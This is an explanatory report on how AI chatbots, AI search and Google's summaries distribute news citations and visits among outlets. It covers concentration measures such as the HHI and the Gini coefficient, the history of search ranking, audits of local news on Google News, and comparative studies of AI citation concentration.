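# How AI search and summaries concentrate attention on established news outlets

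## How AI systems answer news questions, and how concentration is measured

An AI news intermediary is a system that selects and condenses news for a user. These systems include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, AI search engines such as Perplexity, software agents, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. People who once scanned a page of headlines and picked one can now read a few paragraphs with a handful of links. The system determines which news organisations supply the facts in those paragraphs and which get a link.

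Established outlets are news organisations that already have a large audience or a widely known name. They have a stake in how AI search and summaries distribute attention, as do new publications and local outlets, which mainly cover one town, county or region. Search engines and readers' habits already gave some outlets far more attention than others, so the question is whether AI intermediaries favour established outlets more than the search engines and habits they replace. Answering it requires some knowledge of how these systems produce answers and a way to measure concentration.

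### From question to click

Suppose a reader asks ChatGPT why the hospital in their county is closing its maternity ward. The local newspaper broke the story, a regional broadcaster followed it up, and a national newspaper ran a short version. Each step in producing the answer can exclude any of these outlets.

A language model can answer a news question from its training data without searching, and it may then link to no news outlet. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. MediaPost reported figures from Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing data, in which the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search ranged from 15% to 66.3%. That share fell every month from November 2025 through February 2026. A question about this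 week's hospital closure is more likely than most to trigger a search, but a question about the hospital's history might not.

If the system does search, it usually rewrites the question. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never typed "CHS-114", so the second query depends on the pages the first one returned. In the maternity ward example, the wording of the query determines whether the local paper's headline matches it. Location also affects the search. ChatGPT estimates roughly where a user is from the IP address, and a VPN can make that estimate wrong.

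Retrieval, the step in which the system searches for pages and fetches candidates, has its own requirements for publishers. OpenAI asks publishers who want to appear in ChatGPT's results to let its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, fetch their pages. They must also confirm that their web host or content delivery network (the service that delivers copies of a site's pages to readers) allows the crawler's traffic. A newspaper can exclude itself deliberately through crawler blocking, an instruction to AI companies' bots not to fetch its pages, or be excluded by accident if its hosting company rejects the bots' traffic.

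The system then ranks the results it has found. OpenAI says it uses "multiple factors", which it does not list, to help users find relevant, reliable information, and that it guarantees nobody a place. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, describe the whole process of querying, retrieving, ranking and writing as largely opaque from outside. A well-known name could help an outlet during ranking, but an outside observer cannot see whether it does.

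The model writes its answer from the pages it has selected and attaches citations. A citation here means a link to an outlet or a mention of its name, whether or not the user clicks. If a national newspaper has repeated a local paper's findings, the model may draw on that version and cite it instead, even when the local paper's reporting is the main basis for the answer. ChatGPT also has a Sources button that lists the cited pages along with other relevant links, so an outlet's appearance on that list does not prove that it contributed to the answer.

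An AI search system can use a web page without sending the user to it, and the user decides whether to visit. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) therefore shows the visit as a dashed arrow in its diagram of AI search.

Google also turns off its AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows its Top Stories carousel of original reporting instead, which currently favours publishers. The summaries do appear for searches that seek more context on the news. A search for the latest on the maternity ward might therefore bring up headlines, while a search on why rural hospitals close maternity wards might bring up a summary.

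### Retrieval, citation, visits and payment

These four are easy to confuse, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another. Retrieval often leaves no public trace, since a system can fetch a page and then cite a different one, so outside researchers mostly count citations. Minici and colleagues, for instance, collected the links in the finished answers and made no assumptions about how the models they audited worked internally.

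A referral is a visit to an outlet's site that starts from a link in a search engine or AI answer. Shi and colleagues used the browsing records of American households to measure the share of ChatGPT sessions and Google queries that led to at least one outside visit. The share was far lower for ChatGPT. They also note that the sites people visit from an AI answer can differ from the sites used to produce it. A site might also receive a large share of AI referrals but have fewer visitors overall, because AI answers replaced conventional searches that would have brought more.

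An outlet that ChatGPT cites every day may earn nothing from those citations. It can earn money when readers visit its site and see advertisements or subscribe. It can also earn money without any visits through a licensing deal, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use or display its journalism.

One company can own several outlets, so counting outlets differs from counting owners. CBS News and CNN came under one owner when Paramount Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, but a reader who saw both names in an answer would still count two outlets. An outlet's size also doesn't determine its reliability. A county newspaper with a few thousand readers can score well on accuracy, and a state-controlled broadcaster with little editorial independence can have millions of viewers. Audience size is measured by traffic, but reliability requires a judgement about accuracy.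 For this, Minici and colleagues used a list of Wikipedia editors' consensus about sources and ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a watchdog site that grades outlets' factual reporting from "very low" to "very high".

### How many people get news this way

Few people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute, found that 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% named AI as their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was highest among people who already follow the news closely. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they ask follow-up questions and 35% said they ask for the latest news. A third had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a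 news source is, so chatbots can influence outlets' reputations as well as their visibility.

The survey figures cover standalone chatbots but not AI Overviews in Google search, so the share of people who encounter AI-written news in some form is probably higher. According to the same Digital News Report, as quoted by Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, nearly all the remaining growth in online news as a preferred source is going to third parties: social media, video networks and AI chatbots.

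OpenAI's figure is much larger. On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was roughly one-fifth of Google's query volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). The count includes every question that leads ChatGPT to search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). It excludes requests that ChatGPT answers without searching, such as defining a term.

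*OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Fry as defining a search somewhat differently, to include "basically anything" that a user would once have taken to a traditional search engine. That would cover looking up definitions, which people have always done on Google. The error could also run the other way, because ChatGPT searches the web for many prompts in which the user didn't ask for a search. Fry gave no Google total, period or region. Outside estimates are lower. Ahrefs, another search-marketing data company, put ChatGPT at about 12% of Google's volume for traditional search queries, and its competitor seoClarity put it at 7.5%. Ahrefs got close to a fifth only by comparing all 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT prompts, including those for coding and writing, with about 13.7 billion daily Google searches. Its estimate dates from February, so growth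 since then may explain part of the gap.

None of these figures is specific to news. Minici and colleagues estimated from large collections of conversations that between 1.3% and 5% of queries to language models concern news. If that range holds for ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, people ask it roughly 32 million to 125 million news questions a day.

### Putting a number on concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share of, for example, citations or visits. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice, which uses the index to judge mergers, gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all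 of it. American merger authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. These thresholds are meant for merger review and do not show when a reader's supply of news becomes too narrow.

Because an HHI is hard to picture, researchers often divide 10,000 by it to get the effective number of outlets, which is the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same concentration. A simpler measure is the combined share of the ten largest outlets, though some studies use the top four. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is based on a Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of citations with outlets ordered from least to most cited. If all outlets are cited equally, the curve is a straight diagonal and the Gini is 0. The further the curve falls below that diagonal, the closer the Gini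 is to 1.

Three invented sets of citations show how the measures differ.

| Citations | HHI | Effective outlets | Top-four share | Top-ten share | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outlets with 10% each | 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| One outlet with 37%, nine with 7% each | 1,810 | 5.5 | 58% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Ten outlets with 10% each, ninety with none | 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 0.90 |

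With ten equal outlets, the HHI is ten times 100, or 1,000. If one outlet has 37% and the other nine have 7% each, the HHI rises to 1,369 + 441 = 1,810. All ten still appear in the answers, but the concentration is that of a market with about five and a half equal outlets, just over the U.S. threshold for "highly concentrated". The top-ten share is 100% in both cases, and becomes useful only when there are many more than ten outlets to compare. In the last row, adding ninety outlets that the system never cites does not change the HHI but raises the Gini to 0.90. Whether a study counted uncited outlets therefore matters when using its results to judge what happens to local newspapers.

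Real news markets also show how much one large owner can raise the HHI. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, computed the HHI of news traffic by owner for 77 countries. The United Kingdom has 215 identifiable owners and an HHI of 1,877, while Türkiye has only 26 owners and a lower HHI of 1,360. The BBC accounts for the difference because its 40% share of British news traffic contributes 1,600 points. The HHI also depends heavily on which websites count as news. The American figure falls by a factor of four when large platforms are excluded.

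Grouping outlets by owner can only raise the index or leave it unchanged. If one company bought two of the ten equal outlets in the table, the HHI by owner would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, with no change in what readers see. Across the countries in Carragher's data, the HHI by owner is typically 1.30 times the HHI by outlet. The ownership records come from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, which can lag behind recent acquisitions.

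The index also depends on whose citations are counted together. If two chatbots each cite only one outlet, and the outlets are different, each chatbot has an HHI of 10,000. Pooling equal numbers of their citations gives 5,000, which doesn't describe what either chatbot's users see. Carragher therefore computes the index for each AI system separately before averaging. Shi and colleagues take similar care with households, since people may each visit only a few favourite sites even when their combined visits are spread widely.

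The amplification ratio, which compares AI systems with what came before, is the HHI of AI citations divided by the HHI of audience traffic for the same outlets. If the ten outlets had equal audiences and the AI system cited them in the 37-and-7 pattern, the ratio would be 1.81. A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that a system prefers big names, because an AI answer cites few sources, and Carragher acknowledges that some extra concentration may be unavoidable. A ratio of exactly 1 can also hide changes in which outlets get the most attention. If audiences and citations both follow the 37-and-7 pattern, the ratio is 1 even when the outlet with 37% of the citations has only 7% of the audience. Detecting such a change requires comparing each outlet's rank by citations with its rank by audience.

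The choice of baseline matters just as much, because an AI system could easily look concentrated against one baseline and ordinary against another. Carragher compared AI citations with web traffic, which reflects readers' habits and everything else that brings people to a site. Minici and colleagues asked each model for ten recent articles on a topic and compared the answers with the top ten results in Google News, a single competing service.

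## What search engines and news aggregators did to large and small outlets

Ranking systems had shaped both of these baselines, web traffic and Google News, long before chatbots. Google's search results and its news aggregator, which collects links to other outlets' stories, strongly influenced which articles people found. In August 2018, Google search supplied half of the outside traffic to online publishers and 22.4% of all their traffic, according to Parse.ly analytics figures cited in *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019). Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether search traffic mostly makes big sites bigger.

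### Ranking pages by their links

Google was the first search engine to rank pages mainly by PageRank, a score that a page earns from the links pointing to it. A link from a high-scoring page is worth more than a link from an obscure one, and a page that links to many others divides its value among them. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, give the formula as

PR(p) = d + (1 − d) × [PR(q₁)/c₁ + … + PR(qₘ)/cₘ]

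Here q₁ to qₘ are the pages that link to page p, and each c is the number of links going out of the corresponding page. The formula describes an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random but, with probability d at each step, gets bored and jumps to a random page. The higher a page's score, the more often the surfer lands on it. Other accounts use d for the probability of following a link and usually set it at 0.85, which is equivalent to a d of 0.15 in Cho and Roy's notation.

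Suppose the web has only two pages, an old newspaper report on rural hospitals and a county library's reading list on the same subject, and each links to the other. Today another newspaper publishes a third page, a new report that is just as good as the old one and links to it for background. No page links to the new report yet.

| Page | Score today | Score if the library also links to the new report |
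|---|---|---|
| Old report | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Library reading list | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| New report | 0.15 | 0.64 |

The new report has only the 0.15 that every page gets from random jumps. The old report has that plus 85% of the scores of the two pages that link to it, or 0.15 + 0.85 × (1.39 + 0.15) = 1.46. One of those pages is the new report, which raises the old report's score by crediting it with a link. The old report scores almost ten times as high, and the calculation doesn't take into account the quality of either report.

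One link from the library would more than quadruple the new report's score. But the librarian has to find the new report before linking to it, and a search engine will show the old one above it. By 2004, Google's actual ranking used more than 100 factors, so a page with few links could still rank well if it closely matched the query.

### Did search make popular pages more popular?

Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages that were present both times. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

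That doesn't show how much search engines contributed, since people who never use them also come across popular pages more often. Cho and Roy couldn't observe a web without search engines, so they modelled one. In their first model, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, meaning the share of web users who like it. In their second model, people find pages only through a single search engine, which shows everyone the same list in order of popularity.

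The second model depends on how popularity turns into visits. Query logs from AltaVista, an early search engine, suggested that clicks fall with the 3/2 power of a result's position on the list. A large sample of the web suggested that position depends on the 3/2 power of PageRank. Together these make visits proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. A page that 90% of users like then gets about 140 times as many visits as a page that 10% like, compared with nine times as many if users only followed links.

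Cho and Roy then tracked an excellent new page that only one user in 100 million liked at the start. It took about 25 units of time to become popular when people followed links and 1,650 units when they searched, or 66 times as long. The page went unnoticed for nearly all of that time and then became popular almost at once. A search engine that spotted good pages early and promoted them briefly could therefore make them popular sooner than link-following would. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues proposed ranking results partly at random because popularity is a poor guide to the quality of pages that few people have seen.

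The political scientist Matthew Hindman and two co-authors had made a related argument at a conference in 2003. They studied links to political websites and concluded that a few heavily linked sites dominate, even though anyone can publish online. This idea became known as "googlearchy", but nobody had yet checked whether heavily linked sites received as much traffic as it implied.

In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) compared links with traffic for 28,164 websites, most of them picked at random. The link counts came from Yahoo and the traffic figures from Alexa, a company whose browser toolbar recorded the sites its users viewed. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links as another should get about ten times the traffic. Under the simple search model, it should get 63 to 178 times as much, depending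 on whose measurements go into the model. Such a site actually got about six times as much over the part of the data that a simple curve fitted, and traffic levelled off among the most heavily linked sites.

Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to people typing different queries. Cho and Roy's model assumes that everyone sees the same ranked list. But a search for the maternity ward in a named county matches few pages, and the web's most popular pages are mostly not among them, so a page that would rank millionth overall can come first. Fortunato and colleagues used 200,000 real AltaVista queries to estimate how many pages a query matches. When they added a realistic mix of broad and narrow queries to the search model, its predictions closely fitted the traffic data.

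The traffic figures came from users of Alexa's toolbar, who were not a random sample of the public, and covered whole sites, while the link counts covered only their main pages. Fortunato and colleagues allow for other explanations, such as people seeing less need to link to sites that search engines already put first. They also compared sites at one point in time rather than following new pages trying to gain an audience, which were Cho and Roy's main worry.

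Which model fits news better probably depends on the story. When a secretary of state is about to lose his job, many people search for the same name and see much the same results, as in Cho and Roy's model. A search about one county's hospital is much closer to the case Fortunato and colleagues modeled.

More recent figures show search traffic as either dispersed or concentrated, depending on the measure. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) used estimates of visits from conventional search to 8,082 news and media sites. They found an HHI of only 57 for 2025, equivalent to about 175 outlets with equal shares, so no single outlet dominated. Yet the largest fifth of the sites, ranked by their search traffic in 2022, received roughly 95% of the visits, leaving about 5% for the other 6,500 or so.

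### Scoring the outlet as well as the article

An article published an hour ago has hardly any links pointing to it, so a news search engine choosing among fifty new articles on the same event needs some other signal. The outlet's record is an obvious candidate.

Google applied in September 2003 for a patent on using the quality of news sources to rank their articles, and the U.S. patent office granted it in August 2009. *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (Curtiss, Bharat and Schmitt, 2009) describes how to give each news source a quality score, based on thirteen listed signals, and use it to move the source's articles up or down. The patent names CNN and the BBC as outlets with a reputation for high quality, and adds that "local news sources, such as hometown news sources, may be of lower quality".

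| Signal | How the patent proposes to measure it |
|---|---|
| Output | Number of non-duplicate articles in a period such as a week or month |
| Article length | Average number of words or sentences |
| Importance of coverage | Number of other articles on the same stories |
| Breaking news | Time between the first report of an event and the outlet's own |
| Usage | Clicks from the news search engine, adjusted for how often readers had the chance to click |
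| Human opinion | Reader polls, evaluators' scores, Pulitzer Prizes, the outlet's age |
| Circulation | Published web audience figures or print circulation |
| Staff size | Number of different journalists' names on articles |
| Bureaus | Number of news bureaus |
| Original reporting | People, places and organisations that other articles on the story don't mention |
| Breadth | Number of topics or sections |
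| International reach | Number of countries that visitors or links come from |
| Writing style | Automated tests of spelling, grammar and reading level |

Most of these numbers rise with the size of the newsroom or the audience. A county newspaper with three reporters has few bylines, no bureaus and few readers abroad. The measure of importance also puts such a paper at a disadvantage, because it counts how many other articles covered the same subject as each of an outlet's articles, then adds up the counts. In an example from Curtiss and colleagues, an article about the loss of the space shuttle Columbia would count for 500 if there were 500 other articles on the subject. A scoop about the county hospital that one other outlet followed up would count for one.

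The small paper is most likely to score well on the signals for breaking news and original reporting. It can do well on both if it publishes the hospital story first and names administrators and doctors whom nobody else has interviewed. One version of the method would count only an outlet's five best signals. Curtiss and colleagues suggest this version for outlets with missing data, but it would also keep a good local paper from losing points for having no foreign bureaus.

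The final ranking combines the article's original score with the outlet's quality score, and the patent gives example weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and a local article matches the query better than a national one, scoring 0.80 against 0.70. If the local paper has a quality score of 0.2 and the national paper 0.9, the local article ends up with 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and the national article with 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74. A weight of one-fifth on the outlet's score can therefore reverse the order when the original scores are close, as they often are for articles on the same event.

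A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the methods it describes. Search Engine Watch's *Google News Patent & What May (Or May Not) Be Happening* pointed out, about 18 months after the filing, that Google News might already be using all, some or none of these ideas. Companies also patent methods that they later change or drop. The patent is good evidence of what three Google inventors considered a sign of quality in 2003, but weaker evidence of how Google News has ranked anything since.

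Google later put more emphasis on original reporting, at least in public. In September 2019 its vice president for news announced that articles the company identified as significant original reporting could stay prominent for longer (Gingras, 2019, *Elevating original reporting in Search*). Google also issued new guidelines telling the more than 10,000 people who rate its search results to give the highest rating to reporting that reveals information people would not otherwise have known. Their ratings don't move individual results, but Google uses them to evaluate and improve its algorithms. A month later Google received a follow-up patent, again called *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (2019), whose first claim is about names that appear in one outlet's article and not in others'.

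A county paper that breaks the story of its hospital's closure could gain from this change, because larger outlets' later versions would be less likely to push its article down the page. But the same guidelines told raters to treat prestigious awards and a history of original reporting as strong evidence of a good reputation, and a site that opened last month has neither. Bohn and Hollister (2019), in *Google is changing its search algorithm to prioritize original news reporting*, wrote that nobody outside Google really knew what the consequences would be.

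### What the audits counted

Outside researchers can't see the ranking formula, but they can run searches and count which outlets appear. Trielli and Diakopoulos studied Google's Top Stories box this way from 30 October to 30 November 2017. They took 188 queries about serious news from Google's own list of trending stories and ran each one every minute for 24 hours, recording the three articles in the box. They used a browser with no search history and a server in Ohio.

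Of the 678 outlets that appeared, 20 accounted for 52.1% of the appearances, and CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* alone accounted for 23.0%. CNN appeared in the results for 106 of the 188 queries, while 313 outlets, many of them local, appeared for only one. Google also strongly favoured recent articles. Those less than a day old made up 83.5% of appearances, and they had had little time to accumulate links.

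Individual queries differed greatly. For "rex tillerson", the secretary of state Donald Trump was reportedly about to replace, 38 outlets appeared, but the *New York Times* had 41.3% of the appearances and CNN 33.9%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 2,850, equivalent to three and a half outlets with equal shares. For "sammamish", a city in Washington State where a crime had made the news, three local outlets appeared, each with a third of the appearances. That gives an HHI of 3,333, which is even more concentrated than the Tillerson results. A high HHI for one query may only mean that few outlets covered the story.

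Trielli and Diakopoulos also looked up most of the same queries in GDELT, a database that monitors news sites around the world, and found about ten times as many sources as Top Stories had shown. The box had only three places, so some selection was unavoidable. They had no figures for what readers would have seen without Google, so they could show that attention in Top Stories was concentrated but not that Google had increased the concentration.

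*Auditing local news presence on Google News* (Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes, 2020) examined local outlets. The researchers searched Google News for 32 terms in every county in the United States, including the county's name in each query, and collected 12.29 million responses. Half the terms were local, such as "school board" and "traffic", and half were of general interest, such as "Syria" and "taxes". The Gini coefficient for the outlets in the results was 0.825, which is very unequal. National outlets came out ahead even in searches on local topics, according to Penn Today's *Google News prioritizes national media over local*, a summary from the researchers' university. *How Google is hurting local news* (Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka, 2020) said that Google News was sending readers and advertising money away from local outlets. Lelkes told the Annenberg School for Communication, in *Google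 News Prioritizes National Media over Local*, that he doubted Google had set out to help the *New York Times* over the *South Jersey Times*.

Magnusson (2021), an economist at Google, disputed both the figure and the conclusion in *Local News in Google News*. He objected that Fischer and colleagues had pooled the results from all counties before calculating the Gini. When results are pooled, the *Sacramento Bee*'s absence from a search for weather near Boston counts as inequality. Magnusson used their data to calculate a separate Gini for each county and averaged them.

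| Search terms | Gini, all counties pooled | Gini, average of counties |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 terms | 0.825 | 0.69 |
| Local terms | 0.668 | 0.289 |
| General-interest terms | 0.807 | 0.456 |

The gap between the columns is partly arithmetic. Imagine 100 counties, each with its own newspaper, and one national newspaper. If one search in each county returns one article from the county's paper and one from the national paper, the Gini within each county is 0. Across all the counties, the national paper appears 100 times and each local paper once, so the pooled Gini is 0.49. The county figure describes the choice a reader sees, while the pooled figure describes how attention adds up nationally, which matters to a publisher whose advertising income depends on total visits. The pooled figure would be high even if Google treated every local paper fairly in its own county.

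Magnusson's version has its own weakness, which he mentions in a footnote. It omits from a county's calculation any outlet that never appears in the results for that county. This can make the Gini much lower, as in the invented table in the previous section. If Google News never showed a county's only newspaper, Magnusson's method wouldn't detect the omission. He grants that Google News could unfairly exclude a relevant outlet, but answers that Fischer and colleagues' calculation would omit it too.

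Magnusson makes a stronger case about what people saw when they searched for local news. From Fischer and colleagues' charts, he estimates that local outlets supplied at least three-quarters of the first five results for half of the local terms, and less than half only for "weather". For most general-interest terms, the local share was at least a quarter. He estimated these figures by eye because he could not reproduce the charts from the published code, but if they are roughly right, people who searched for local topics mostly got local outlets. He also notes that the Gini coefficient for American newspaper circulation is about 0.65, so the 0.69 he found for all terms together is not far from the existing concentration of readers. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the audit, later published both Magnusson's *Local news in Google News* (2022) and Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes' *Reply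 to: Local news in Google News* (2022).

### When an aggregator helped small outlets

In an audit, researchers can only count what an aggregator shows. To learn what small outlets gain or lose from the aggregator, they need to see what happens when it disappears or changes, and Google News has done both.

In December 2014 Google closed Google News in Spain, after a new law required aggregators to pay publishers for excerpts. Magnusson summarises the research that followed. Athey, Mobius and Pal found that the closure reduced news reading among Google News users by 20% and publishers' page views by 10%. The losses were especially large for breaking news, serious news and stories that a reader's favourite outlets did not cover. Calzada and Gil found that publishers also lost advertising revenue. In its reports, the economic consultancy NERA concluded that small publishers lost the most and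 that the closure made it harder for new ones to enter the market.

Magnusson cites these studies in his employer's defence, and they are evidence against the idea that Google News simply took readers from small outlets. But they don't settle his disagreement with Fischer and colleagues, because the Spanish studies compare Google News with no Google News, while the American audit examined how Google News divided attention among the outlets it showed. An aggregator can bring a small publisher readers it would never have had and still send most of its users to a few national outlets.

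Readers' habits help explain the Spanish results. Without the aggregator, readers could still go directly to their favourite outlets, but they had lost a page where they might see unfamiliar outlets next to familiar ones. A well-known newspaper can survive that loss more easily than a small site that most of its readers found by chance.

A 2010 change to Google News in the United States gives a more direct test of whether an aggregator can steer readers to local outlets. The site added links to local stories, chosen by the user's location. George and Hogendorn (2013), in *Local News Online*, tracked the news visits of 24,139 American households from April to September 2010. After the change, households were 4–6% more likely to visit a local news outlet. Local outlets' share of online news reading rose, and people visited a wider variety of local sites. George and Hogendorn call the effect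 quite small, and local outlets had few visits to begin with, so the links produced few extra visits. The result does show that some readers will go to local outlets they weren't visiting before if they are shown links to them.

Google made a similar change in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 searches reached record levels and much of the demand was for local updates. According to Search Engine Land's *Google surfacing more local COVID news content to satisfy massive search demand* (2020), the company adjusted Top Stories to make local articles appear more easily and added a separate local news box to its coronavirus results.

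Small outlets did best when the query named a place, when Google used the reader's location, or when Google had set aside space for local stories. They had none of these advantages on national stories. Dozens of outlets had articles about Rex Tillerson, but the Top Stories box fitted only three at a time, and two of the best-known newsrooms in the country took three-quarters of the appearances. A place in the results was still worth having, because Google News and Top Stories showed little more than a headline and readers had to click through to the outlet for the story.

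## How concentrated AI citations and visits are

AI answers don't link to news outlets very often. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined about 65,000 answers that twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave between March and May 2025. The questions came from users of AI Search Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and can vote for the better one. The answers contained 366,087 citations, and 9% were to news outlets, or about one news link for every two answers.

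OpenAI's models divided these links among far fewer outlets than the other models did. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%, and the 20 most-cited outlets together received 67.3%. The top 20 received 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. A rough estimate from the shares Yang lists for these outlets puts the HHI at about 800 for OpenAI, equivalent to twelve outlets with equal shares, and between 50 and 125 for Google and Perplexity, equivalent to at least 80.

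The companies rank differently by Gini coefficient, with OpenAI at 0.83, Perplexity at 0.77 and Google at 0.69. Perplexity's models cited 1,430 news outlets, against 881 for Google's and 707 for OpenAI's, but cited many of them only once or twice. Those occasional citations make Perplexity look more unequal than Google, although a small outlet is better off with one citation than with none.

Yang had no record of what the same people would have found through an ordinary search, so these figures can't show whether AI raised or lowered concentration. They also combine users from many countries. The Chinese portals 163.com and Sohu tie for third on Perplexity's list, behind the BBC and Yahoo, but a reader in Chicago asking about Chicago would probably never see them. The definition of news is also broad and includes TechRadar, Healthline and Know Your Meme.

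Users' votes gave AI companies little reason to change which outlets their answers cite. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, Yang found that the outlets' quality, their political leaning and how many of the links went to news had no detectable effect on which answer won. Users tended to prefer longer answers.

### The same topics on Google News

At 8 p.m. each day from 15 to 21 May 2025, Minici and colleagues asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They also looked up the same topics on Google News as a baseline. All the requests were in English, with the location set to the United States.

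| System | Links returned | Different sites | Average sites per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |

Google News showed about two and a half times as many different sites as Gemini, but it also returned nearly twice as many links, which gave it more chances to include an unfamiliar outlet. GPT-4o mini, a fairer comparison, returned almost as many links as Google News but drew them from fewer than half as many sites. Minici and colleagues also adjusted for the number of links, and their results didn't change.

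The size of the gap varies with the model and the measure. Of the three models, Gemini used the fewest sites overall but the most per topic, which suggests that it returned to the same outlets for different topics. It used fewer sites per topic than Google News, but the difference was not statistically significant. Minici and colleagues also calculated Gini coefficients and found that only GPT-4o mini spread its links significantly less evenly than Google News. Telling the models the reader's wealth, age, gender or political leaning made no significant difference to any of these results.

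Most people don't ask about the news by requesting ten recent articles, and AI companies have since replaced all three models. Minici and colleagues also left out local and regional news. A model that lists eleven sites on the Gaza war might do better or worse on a story about a county hospital.

### British news on four AI tools

*Revealed* (2026), by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, reports on a small experiment with questions closer to everyday use. In October and November 2025, IPPR researchers put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search and collected more than 2,500 links. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport, according to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). Google showed an AI Overview for 61 of them. The researchers counted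 only links within the text of an answer, not those listed at the bottom, which may not have contributed to it.

On each tool, one outlet received between a quarter and two-fifths of all links to news publishers. The last column below shows that share squared, which is the outlet's contribution to the HHI.

| AI tool | Most-cited outlet | Share of news links | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
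| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 |
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | 729 |

Attention looks more concentrated when measured by the share of answers that cite an outlet, because one answer can cite several. *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the *Telegraph* in 4%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, didn't appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. OpenAI, quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and respects the wishes of publishers such as BBC News that don't want it to use their content.

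In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, Nielsen calculated an HHI for each tool from the shares of its ten most-cited news brands. He compared these with 2017 figures that he and Richard Fletcher had calculated for British people who reached online news directly, through search, through aggregators or through social media, and with figures for television viewing and weekly newspaper circulation. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these, including direct visits, which had been the most concentrated online route in 2017.

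Nielsen warns that the 2017 and AI figures are not directly comparable, because most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people read, while the AI figures come from 100 invented queries. Real users would ask about their own football club, town or illness, and that variety might bring in more outlets, but many might also ask about the same few big stories.

By Carragher's more recent figures, however, the BBC has 40% of British news traffic, almost exactly its share of news links in AI Overviews. Google's summaries therefore gave the BBC about as much prominence as it already had. ChatGPT's news links might even be less concentrated than British news traffic, depending on how many went to Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*, the next outlets on its list. But ChatGPT still left out the BBC, the outlet British readers use most.

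### Citations and web traffic in 76 countries

Carragher compared citations with traffic in far more countries. The citation counts come from Ahrefs, which records how often five AI systems, including Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, cite each site when they answer the related questions that Google lists under "People Also Ask" in its search results. The amplification ratio is the HHI of a system's citations divided by the HHI of traffic, and the table gives each system's median ratio across countries.

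| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Countries where citations were more concentrated than traffic | Ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 |

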